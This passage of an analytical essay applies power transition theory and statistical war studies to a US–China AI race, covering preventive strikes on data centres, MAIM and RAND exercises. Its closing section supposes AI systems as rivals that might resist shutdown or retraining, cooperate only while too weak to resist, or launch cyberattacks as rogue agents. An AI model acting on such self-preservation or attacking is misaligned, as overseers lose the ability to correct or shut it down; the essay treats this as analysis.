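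| Force used, with a major power opposing the rising power | 64 | 17% |
| War of any kind | 40 | 11% |
| War, with a major power opposing the rising power | 20 | 5% |

On these figures, a rising power was in a war against a major power about once every 21 years, and most of its disputes did not come close to war. Gill-Tiney also found that Germany, Italy and Japan between the world wars were not the most conflict-prone of the 13. He suggests that scholars may associate these states with war because they lost the Second World War.

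His main outcome is whether the rising power had a dispute with a major power that involved force. It does not record who struck first. In the 1932–1935 dispute over Manchuria, for example, he notes that Japan was trying to tighten its control and the Soviet Union was building up its troops in response. He can use that case to show that shutting out a rival is dangerous, but he can't count it as an attack by a rising power.

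Gill-Tiney's rising powers also include dominant states, not just challengers. He classifies Britain as rising from 1816 to 1856 and the United States as rising from 1920 to 1960, although he treats each as the leading state in the system during those years. By his figures, the United States had 38 percent of world capability on CINC in 1919, while second-place Britain had 11 percent. Even if he had recorded every first attack, his total for rising powers would have included attacks by dominant states.

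He acknowledges that the sample also contains only cases that had already become disputes, so it can show which disputes turn violent but not how often a rise leads to a dispute. It omits cases where a rising power took control of a weaker country and no one threatened force in response. To include them, he would have needed to check every weaker state in every year, which would mean 8,400 yearly observations with 20 weaker states per rising power, or 21,000 with 50.

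Renshon, Lebow, MacDonald and Parent, and Doran and Parsons all recorded which state acted first, but they grouped states by other characteristics and did not compare rising challengers with leaders that fear decline. A test of Organski's theory against Copeland's would need that comparison.

### Why the results differ

There have been too few great-power wars to settle the question statistically. With ten independent wars, a researcher would need to find that rising states started at least nine to rule out chance by the usual standard. If rising states really start two-thirds of such wars, the probability of that result is only about one in ten. Researchers can get more cases by adding small states and minor clashes, as Fogg did, but a border incident between Honduras and Nicaragua may have little in common with a contest for leadership of the international system.

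A few cases can also determine the result of a larger study. Gill-Tiney found a link between monopolizing a weaker state and violence with another major power, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed Britain, which accounts for only 27 of the 368 disputes. The link also disappeared when he measured military power by naval tonnage, though this may be because the tonnage figures begin in 1865 and so leave out the British disputes.

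The choice of which pairs of states to compare can reverse a finding. When Fogg compared all pairs without considering relevance, those with a larger gap in power were more likely to fight. Once he took relevance and the speed of the shift in power into account, those with a smaller gap were more likely to fight. Most pairs consist of weak states that are far apart, with a small gap in power and no reason to go to war, so including them makes war between equally powerful states look less likely.

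The results also depend on how researchers calculate the gap. A state with 0.5 percent of world capability is five times as strong as one with 0.1 percent, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. States with 12 percent and 10 percent are nearly equal, yet they differ by 2 points. The absolute difference therefore puts the first pair closer to parity, which is not how power transition theorists use the word. Fogg found that parity made war more likely when he used the absolute difference. The effect vanished when he used the proportional difference, which is closer to the usual definition of parity, and allowed for lasting differences between pairs of states.

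De Soysa, Oneal and Park found that the choice between CINC and GDP also matters. Fogg prefers CINC because a rich country without much of an army, such as Japan, can do little to coerce others. But he thinks CINC exaggerated China's strength in the early 1960s, when it had a huge population and produced a lot of poor-quality iron. Preparations for war are less likely to create a false transition in GDP, because a government can call up soldiers faster than it can raise GDP.

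### Expected growth and wars that never happened

Using measured growth instead of the growth leaders expected can distort a test of preventive war theory, because a successful preventive war stops the growth that the attacker feared.

Suppose 100 states are each expected to fall behind a rival. Twenty of them attack and end the rival's rise, and the other 80 keep the peace and fall behind. A researcher who looks only at measured growth will find 80 large power shifts without a war and 20 wars without a power shift. Fear of a shift caused all 20 wars, but the researcher would naturally conclude that power shifts make war less likely.

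*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of teaching material on the statistics of war, describes a test of whether later shifts in the balance of power predict disputes between states. Later shifts match the theory more closely than past growth does, but any war that took place would also have affected the later balance. The test also doesn't distinguish between the two states in each pair, so it could not show whether the declining state acted first.

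To address this problem, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated the shifts in power that governments could have foreseen at the time, instead of using the shifts that followed. It found that larger expected shifts went with a greater risk of war. This is the most relevant kind of statistical evidence for the preventive argument, but leaders may not have believed what a forecast from data would predict. Duan's point that dominant powers struggle to identify their future challengers suggests that governments may overlook a shift that a statistical model would predict, or fear one that never comes.

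Counting wars also misses the states that would have fought but won concessions instead. Suppose 100 rising states would each attack if their rivals refused to make concessions, and 95 of the rivals concede, so only five rising states attack. Suppose also that five declining states attack because they cannot trust any agreement. The record would contain five wars begun by each type of state, even though 100 rising states were ready to fight and only five declining states were. A researcher who looked only at the wars might wrongly conclude that rising and declining states are equally dangerous.

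The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. Many declining states might have attacked if their rivals had not slowed an arms programme or offered reassurance, and those cases would not appear as wars either. A count of who attacked therefore measures how often bargaining failed on each side, and is a poor guide to how many rising and declining states would have been willing to fight.

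The table shows how far each study answers the three questions. A dash means the study offers no clear evidence on that question.

| Study | Is war more likely near parity? | Is war more likely during a power shift or overtaking? | Which side begins it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | Not without an overtaking | Yes: half of the overtaking pairs fought | They say the challenger, but from very few wars |
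| Houweling and Siccama | – | Yes, among all great powers | – |
| Kim and Morrow | Parity has no special effect in their model | Shifts can set off small wars that grow | The model shows when a rising state would be willing to fight |
| Lemke and Werner | Yes, especially with a military build-up | – | – |
| De Soysa, Oneal and Park | Depends on the measure of power | Depends on the measure of power | – |
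| Lebow and Valentino | – | No: most transitions are peaceful, and wars often cause them | – |
| Fogg | Yes among relevant pairs, but only by absolute difference | Yes, if the gap is changing quickly | Revisionist states begin about half; the share for rising states is unknown |
| Gill-Tiney | Control of weaker states explains more than relative power | – | – |
| Bell and Johnson | – | Yes, for shifts that governments could expect | Consistent with attacks by declining states |

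## Would the leader or the laggard in an AI race be more likely to strike?

Most of the debate about an AI race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A state that reached AGI well before its rivals might gain a large economic and military advantage. The statistical studies cover states whose power came from armies, factories and populations, so they can't show who would attack in such a race. But the distinction between rank and trend still helps identify the side with a motive for preventive war, which is the one in relative decline. That is the lagging state if the leader is pulling away, and the leader if the lagging state is catching up.

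### Who is declining, and when?

| Situation | Declining side and its motive | Means | Likeliest time to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pulling away; nobody has AGI | The laggard, which fears it will never catch up | Cyberattacks, sabotage or missiles against the leader's data centres | Shortly before it expects the leader to reach AGI |
| Leader pulling away; only the leader has AGI | The laggard, which fears that the leader will soon dictate terms | The same, but less effective as the leader's defences improve | At once, before the leader turns AGI into military power |
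| Laggard catching up; nobody has AGI | The leader, which fears losing first place | Export controls, sabotage or strikes with ordinary forces | Before the laggard draws level |
| Laggard catching up; only the leader has AGI | The leader, which fears losing its monopoly | Ordinary forces, and any weapons or cyber tools that AGI provides | Before the laggard reaches AGI too |

In all four situations the rising side would usually do better to wait, as the bargaining model predicts, unless it thought its rival was about to attack.

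A state can also trail in AI but be strong militarily. It can have thousands of missiles, and it may only need to damage a few large facilities to slow the leader down.

Governments may not know which row of the table describes their situation. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, divides the race into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment. A laggard waiting for the last safe moment to strike could then miss it, or attack a project that was years from success.

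The trend can be just as hard to judge. Suppose the leader's best systems double the length of the tasks they can complete every four months, and the laggard is eight months behind, so the leader's systems can handle tasks four times as long. Later, the doubling time falls to two months and the laggard cuts its delay to six months, so the leader's systems can handle tasks eight times as long. The laggard has gained two months but fallen further behind in capability. If the leader's government counts months and the laggard's compares capabilities, each will think its own side is losing ground.

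### The argument that the laggard strikes

The best-known version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It concerns artificial superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop such a system alone, and therefore to stop the rival by force, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy facilities.

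Rivals have reason to fear the leader whether or not it can control a superintelligence, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would give the leader overwhelming power over other states. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the conclusion of Hendrycks and his co-authors that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects".

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is the name Hendrycks and his co-authors give to a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both. The threat is meant to keep the peace by giving the leader less reason to bid for dominance, and the laggard strikes only if the leader races ahead anyway. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors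 want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes MAIM as "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction". Under mutual assured destruction, a state carries out its threat only after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, it must attack a research project in peacetime, based on an estimate of what that project will soon produce, and do enough damage to matter without provoking a general war.

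### The fear of being overrun

Whether the laggard strikes depends as much on what it expects to lose as on how far behind it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes by every instrument of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. The paper considers an extreme fear, which it calls trampling, that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that feared this might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

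Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage, since the state would also have to protect itself against retaliation. But a rival government might attack because it believed the danger was real. It might also fear a private company's success as much as a government project's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Those writers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

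The laggard may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it to trample others. Suppose an attack on the leader's AI projects has a 15 percent chance of setting off a war that destroys the laggard. If no such war starts, the attack has a 50 percent chance of ending the threat. Whether the laggard should attack then depends on how strong its three doubts are.

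| What the laggard believes | Chance of ruin if it waits | Chance of ruin if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three has a 50% chance of being true | 12.5% | 20% |
| The leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage, with a 50% chance that it tramples others | 50% | 36% |
| The leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage, with a 20% chance that it tramples others | 20% | 24% |

The laggard should attack only in the second case. The 36 percent in that case is the sum of a 15 percent risk of a ruinous war and a 21 percent chance that the laggard avoids that war but fails to stop the leader, which then tramples it. In the third case, the leader has reassured the laggard enough to prevent an attack, though the laggard is not convinced that the leader is harmless. This is why Patell and Guest think rivals' uncertainty makes it more practical for the United States to pursue a strategy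 of restraint, in which it shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite on the temptation to attack preventively, go further and argue that states should not build superintelligence at all. Their reasoning is that the prize that makes racing attractive also makes losing intolerable. If a government tells its public that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, its rivals can hear this too, which gives them a reason to stop that government.

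### Why the leader's promises may not help

A leader that wants to avoid an attack could promise not to exploit its advantage, but Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first is that a penalty large enough to hold the United States to its promise today may not deter it once AI has made it far richer and more powerful. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because the side making the promise may become so strong that nobody can punish it.

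The second difficulty is that governments and their aims change. Rivals might believe that the current American president does not want to dominate them but doubt that the next one will feel the same, or that anyone with that much power would stay moderate. Copeland expects declining states to attack even friendly rivals for a similar reason.

Public promises work partly because leaders who break them suffer politically at home. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling others very hard or impossible even for a government that later wanted to. Other possibilities include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how an AI model behaves, and using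 hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. A rival would still need a way to check that these limits were in place.

If the laggard expects to catch up in ten years, it may need to trust the leader's restraint only until then. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, however, wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust. But their own analysis suggests that trust would be hardest to build when the laggard most needed it, which is when the leader is certain to gain powerful new capabilities that nobody else has.

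### What a strike would achieve

Destroying a data centre would not destroy the knowledge of how to build AI, so a strike would probably only delay the leader. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the leader expects to reach AGI in 24 months and the laggard in 30. An attack that delays the leader by 12 months puts the laggard six months ahead. But the former leader is now the declining side and has the same motive to strike. If it also delays its rival by 12 months, it regains its six-month lead, and both states reach AGI a year later than they would have without fighting. If the laggard had started 18 months behind, its attack would still have left it six months behind.

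Sabotage is therefore most useful to a laggard that is close behind, which also has the best chance of winning the race peacefully. A laggard that is far behind has more to fear but would need to delay the leader for much longer, perhaps by striking repeatedly.

The leader can also make a strike less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If resilience cut the attack's chance of ending the threat from 50 percent to 10 percent in the table's second case, the laggard's chance of ruin if it attacked would rise from 36 percent to 53 percent,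 slightly more than if it waited.

This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A leader whose data centres could survive an attack would have less reason to fear one and less reason to hold back from a bid for dominance. Resilience is therefore safer if the laggard doubts that AGI will bring lasting dominance. A laggard that is sure it will may strike before the leader finishes protecting its facilities.

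Recent fighting shows that data centres are vulnerable. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran sent drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes caused fires, damaged buildings and disrupted their power. Iran was far behind in the AI race, so a state does not need advanced AI to attack the facilities that AI depends on. But Iran was already at war and was retaliating, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a laggard would start a war to stop an AI project. Gulf data centres are also much easier for Iran to reach than American ones would be for China.

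### The argument that the leader strikes

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state seems more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, applied it to AGI, and considered three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. Patell and Guest place their estimate of the danger at the low extreme of the literature, and that of Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high extreme.

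Their low estimate concerns what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, so it does not depend on progress stalling. It is not a statistical finding, because no state has ever had AGI to defend.

There are good reasons to expect more danger from a leader with a monopoly on AGI than from a laggard. Before AGI exists, a laggard would have to risk war over a technology that may not work or matter much. After the leader has built it, both sides can see what it does. The leader also has more to attack with and a weaker target. The leader would then resemble the attacker in Copeland's theory, a dominant power that can still win but expects to lose its advantage. A laggard that strikes because it is falling behind looks more like Japan in 1941.

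The leader has the strongest motive to strike when its monopoly on AGI gives it a great advantage but its rival will soon catch up. If AGI brings only modest benefits, a rival's success is not worth a war. If AGI lets the leader improve its systems ever faster, the leader can keep pulling away and has no need to attack. The laggard, however, has more to fear, and so more reason to strike, the more lasting the leader's advantage is.

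A leader with a monopoly could also bargain from strength, tighten export controls or secretly sabotage the rival's project instead of going to war. The United States, for example, did not fight to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

The answer also depends on when we make the comparison. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone attacks to prevent a monopoly. Suppose also that 30 percent of races produce a monopoly that lasts long enough for the leader to attack to keep it, and that the leader does so in 5 percent of those cases. Once such a monopoly exists, its holder is the greater danger, but at the start of the race the chance of an attack to preserve a monopoly is only 1.5 percent, lower than the chance of an attack to prevent one.

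The risk also depends on what governments think AGI will do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed a RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025). He concludes that the race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He thinks this conclusion puts AI policy experts in a difficult position, because explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to fight over it.

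### Stokes's proposal

Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work through when and how they might stop China, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China wins. In a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes describes how a state could sabotage the leading state's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option.

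Stokes recommends that the government plan for the decision, though TechRadar's headline makes his proposal sound like a call to bomb China. The same report also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. But Stokes includes military strikes among the options, so his proposal is a clear example of an analyst in the leading state considering a preventive attack.

It is less clear that this counts as an attack by the leader. The United States leads now, and Stokes is concerned with what it should do if a surprise Chinese breakthrough changed that. Just before China reached AGI, the United States might still have the better-known models, but it would be declining. Afterwards it would be behind and still declining. An American attack could therefore support either the prediction that leaders strike or the prediction that laggards do, depending on whether it came before or after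 China reached AGI. In both cases it would support the prediction that declining states attack.

China's reaction suggests that this kind of planning is itself risky. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It notes that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, helped found CNAS, and says the report's ideas could one day become policy. A think tank's proposal is weak evidence of what the American government would do. But if Chinese leaders read it as Global Times does, they have more reason to protect their data centres, hide their progress and prepare to strike first in a crisis.

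### Which case fits the United States and China?

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China in frontier models by a matter of months. Either country could still be the declining power. China has the preventive motive if American and Chinese officials expect the lead to grow as AI systems help to build their successors, and the United States has it if they expect China to catch up.

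A comparison of frontier models also leaves out much of what would make AI useful in a war. The Cipher Brief quotes a warning that a three-month gap in model performance "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. Doing that well depends on operational data, links to command systems and officers' willingness to rely on AI. Comparisons of released models don't reveal what a developer is keeping to itself either, which a rival government would most want to know before deciding whether to attack.

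China may care more about using AI throughout its economy than about reaching AGI first, which would give it less reason to start a war over AGI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's focus on spreading cheap, near-frontier models whose weights anyone can download, partly because American export controls limit its access to chips. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Rhodium Group also notes China's hold over critical raw materials and components such as magnets and batteries. China could use that hold to slow the United States without bombing anything.

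The American lead is therefore narrow, and may be growing or shrinking. If a few months alone with AGI were enough to secure a lasting advantage, China would have a strong motive to strike before the United States built AGI, as Hendrycks and his colleagues expect. If AGI brought great power but a lasting advantage took longer to secure, the United States would have the motive to strike that Burdette and Demelash describe, because China would soon have AGI too. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If that took many years, a lead of a few months would give neither side much reason to start a war.

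## How far does reasoning from past wars carry over to AI?

Fearon's bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear-armed states enough to give either one a reason to attack. He makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on whether a race to AGI would cause wars. If he is right, the state that is behind has less to fear from losing the race than most predictions of an attack assume, and the leader has less to gain from winning it.

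### What nuclear weapons change

A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. It would be almost helpless against a determined major power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. The United States has an enormous lead in wealth, soldiers and warheads, yet it has not even persuaded North Korea to stop building weapons. An economic boom driven by AGI would only add to that lead.

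To escape this situation, a state would need AGI to provide either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is about 63 percent. If the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon, that chance is still about 10 percent. The rival could use decoys to make the strike less likely to succeed, and could get around a missile defence by smuggling weapons into the country or sending them underwater.

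Even a small risk of nuclear war can remove the motive for preventive war. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked because its rival's chance of victory was about to rise from 30 to 70 percent, and war would cost each side only 0.1 of the prize. Suppose the war also has a 5 percent chance of going nuclear, and nuclear war would cost each side five times the value of the prize. That adds 0.25 to each side's expected cost, and the declining state no longer attacks. Any cost above about 0.17 for each side would stop it.

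Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than they protect its claims to disputed territory. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize such territory, for example if China used better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that expected to lose such a dispute could still have a motive to strike early.

### What leaders believe

Governments may attack because of a danger that does not exist. Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends less on what AGI can do than on what national leaders expect it to do. In the previous section's example, an attack had a 15 percent chance of starting a ruinous war and otherwise a 50 percent chance of ending the threat. On those figures, the laggard should attack if it thinks there is more than about a 26 percent chance that the leader will destroy it. A laggard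 that believed the chance was 30 percent would therefore attack, even if the true chance were 1 percent.

Mueller argues that AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a reason to use force and they then decided that force was worth the risk. Many governments have feared and hated each other without taking that second step, so he does not conclude that war is likely. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival is insecure. But AI companies have good reason to exaggerate it to investors, and he thinks they shape expectations more than the American government does.

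A laggard may also expect to lose the race and accept that outcome. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and then put it to better use. In that case, attacking those companies would destroy research that China hoped to steal. The strategy seems feasible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state spies.

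### A race that is hard to observe

In 1914 German leaders could follow Russia's railway building and knew roughly when its army would be ready. Sarah Kreps points out in her chapter that AI has no such visible signs, because progress lies in data, code and private computing centres. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may assume the worst about each other. A faster race could therefore be safer if governments could follow it through published test results and records of computing use. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety. Kreps also acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it.

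Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. A laggard that does not know it is losing has no motive for preventive war, and one that suspects it is losing may not trust the evidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is about to reach AGI. The laggard's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80 percent of the years when this is true and in 20 percent of the years when it is not. Only about one alarm in six would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not about to reach AGI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concludes that uncertainty could either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or make leaders more cautious.

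There may be no single AI breakthrough to detect. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expects AI to improve through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and much of its practical advantage to take years to appear. It reports that Chinese experts do not currently think China is approaching a point of decisive disadvantage. Krainin showed that a slow shift can still cause a preventive war, but only if leaders trust their long-range forecasts, and forecasts of AI are very uncertain.

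### Sabotage instead of war

War brings the attacker heavy losses, but a cyberattack may bring very few. Mueller notes that strong defences do little to deter an attack when the attacker risks little by trying. Suppose stopping a rival's project is worth 100 units to the attacker, and any attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected benefit of an attempt is then 5 units, which justifies a cyberattack that sets the attacker back 1 unit but not a missile strike that sets it back 20.

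Threats of retaliation may not deter an attack on an AI project if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. Even if it can, retaliation in kind may not worry a laggard, because the laggard would be accepting damage to its own weaker project in exchange for damaging a stronger one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that repeated play makes this rivalry worse, although it often makes cooperation easier in such games. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI.

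These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they do not predict what governments will do. But they suggest how AI could weaken the link between decline and attack. A rising state that can sabotage its rival secretly and with little loss to itself can attack while it keeps rising, so it no longer has to choose between attacking and waiting.

Analysts disagree about how much sabotage can achieve. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base mutual assured AI malfunction partly on the claim that sabotaging a dangerous AI project is relatively easy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both claims may be true, because ruining one project is much easier than stopping a whole country's research. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may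 do less damage. Sabotage therefore seems more likely than war, though a state that discovers it may retaliate more strongly than the saboteur expected.

### The case for resilience

Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces.

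The main advantage of this strategy over preventive attack is that it works even if the government is wrong about who is ahead or when AGI will arrive. Strengthening defences too early wastes money, while attacking too early may start an unnecessary war. Spare data centres also don't threaten anyone, although a rival might see some of the new military capabilities as preparation for an attack.

The strategy will not stop every cheap cyberattack, and much of its cost comes long before any benefit. Mueller warns that private companies may resist paying for protection they do not think they need.

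### When companies hold the power

Power transition theorists generally assume that a government can draw on its country's power. But private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, and their aims may differ from their government's. Kreps worries that a company's mistake or competitive move could set off a crisis that no government intended.

The commitment problem is harder when companies build the AI, because a government that promises restraint must also make its companies comply, and its rival must believe that it can. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by an American company. Such doubts could make them less afraid of a deliberate American bid for dominance but more afraid of an accident. A government may also not know how far ahead its own companies are.

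### What the exercises show

RAND built one of its crisis exercises, Two Moonshots, partly around this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support.

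Participants had to judge whether both claims were believable. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to reach it an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. People with the same information recommended different policies, which supports Mueller's view that beliefs matter.

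The exercise does not show whether rising or declining states are more likely to attack, because every group advised the American government and received the same two pieces of news. The United States went from a leader that might soon lose its place to one that might already have AGI, but no group faced the reverse situation or took China's side. RAND's Rich Girven says his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine AGI scenarios. He says the aim is to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do.

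AI systems can also play one of the governments. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, in which an AI agent played Beijing and a bipartisan group of people played Washington. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, including ports, freight railways and airports. The game did not involve a race for AGI or compare rising and declining powers.

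Such a comparison should be possible because, according to War on the Rocks, AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, whereas people need months to play dozens. Researchers could repeat one crisis many times and change only whether a state expected to gain or lose power. If declining states attacked in 50 percent of games and rising ones in 30 percent, about 90 games of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the experiment would measure the model's behaviour, not a government's. A language model that has learned from books about 1914 may repeat claims from those books about declining powers.

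### If AI systems were the rivals

Fearon and Mueller both write about wars between states. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems that act on their own. Mueller sets aside the possibility of such systems taking control of military forces and starting wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer to treating AI systems as adversaries. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, describes how participants advised the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. One of their most important needs was to find out who was responsible, which could be difficult in practice. On Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, some of the supposed agents turned out to be people (Mazarr, *AI as Strategist*, 2026). The exercise is about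 how the United States should respond, so it offers little evidence on whether AI systems would attack because their power was rising or falling.

Theories of power transition make assumptions that are easier to make about states than about AI systems, so we would need separate evidence for them before applying the theories to AI. Copeland assumes that great powers want to survive. Developers can copy an AI system, switch it off and restart it, so we would need to know whether it tries to avoid being shut down and whether it treats a copy as a continuation of itself. Organski's theory requires a challenger with lasting goals that the existing order frustrates. An AI system may have no such goals. Its copies may also pursue different goals, and then we could not treat them as a single rival.

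States can bargain by dividing territory or trade, but it is unclear what an AI system would want or how it could keep what it received. Its developers might promise not to retrain it and then retrain it anyway. It might cooperate only while it was too weak to resist. Each side would then face a commitment problem, and would have less experience than states do in judging whether the other would keep its word.

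It would be hard to say whether an AI system was rising or declining, because AI as a whole may be gaining power while each model can expect its developers to replace it within months. A model would resemble a declining state, with little reason to wait, if its successor would not share its goals, but it could be patient if its successor would pursue the same ones.
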